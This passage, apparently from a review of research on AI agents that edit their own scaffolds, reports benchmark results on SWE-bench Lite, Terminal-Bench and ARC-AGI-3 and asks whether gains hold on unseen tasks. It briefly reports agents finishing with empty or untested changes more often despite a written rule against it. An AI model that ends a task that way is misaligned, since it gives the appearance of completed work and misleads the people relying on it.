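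In one experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash used a crude 142-line scaffold and solved 2 of 40 held-out problems from SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks. A stronger model then edited one part of the scaffold at a time, subject to validation and a cost limit, and the score rose to 16. An edit that raised the number of turns from 12 to 18 failed validation because it improved results on the development tasks but worsened them on the validation tasks. However, a rewrite of the whole scaffold without validation solved 17 problems at nearly ten times the running cost. The safeguards therefore greatly reduced the running cost in this experiment but did not improve accuracy.

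Written rules alone did not help. The first rule prohibited the agent from finishing with an empty or untested change, but the share of runs that ended this way rose from 15% to 30% on the 20 problems from one project. Code that blocked such endings reduced the rate to zero. Using a more capable model to propose edits may not help much. In research that Shah and Kathrotia review, mid-sized models that could follow instructions well enough proposed edits as effective as those from frontier models.

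### Whether the gains hold on unseen tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier reports of self-improving scaffolds for measuring final scores on the same benchmark tasks that had guided the edits, and for not checking whether the same amount of computing, used for repeated attempts, would have helped as much.

The researchers divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for editing the scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The average final test score across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini was 63.2% both before and after the edits. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The results show no sign of a general improvement, though a test of 34 tasks could have missed a small one.

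When the agents had no tests and relied on their own judgement, editing the scaffold lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, while the other two models gained slightly. The average across all three fell from 68.2% to 67.4%. It rose to 72.3% when the scaffold was left unchanged and each model made five attempts and chose among them.

HarnessFix did improve results on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks, so the two studies seem to conflict. One difference is that HarnessFix diagnosed recurring flaws and restricted each edit. Another is that it had more room for improvement, since GPT-5 mini started at 17.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures in their test may come from the models, because a basic command line is enough for most of the tasks their models could solve. But HarnessFix also raised Gemini 3 Pro from 46.1% to 55.9%, so a weak starting model is not the whole explanation.

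Results were much better in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, letting agents edit their own memory, tools and instructions while they played raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, compared with a fixed scaffold under the same 2,000-action limit. Nearly half of the gain for Opus came from a memory feature that the researchers had switched off in the fixed scaffold. Most of the rest came with new skills and tools, such as one that compared successive frames of the game. The agents made these edits for one game at a time, so the scores don't show that the edits would help elsewhere.

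Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an agent repairing its own surroundings as it works, and it depended on feedback from the game that the agent could trust. The other successful repairs also had a check outside the agent's judgement, such as a machine starting or a set of validation tasks. Current agents can therefore repair many flaws in a scaffold when they have a sound test of whether the repair worked. The agent with the wrong leap-year test has no such test, because the one that would normally check its repair is what needs repairing.
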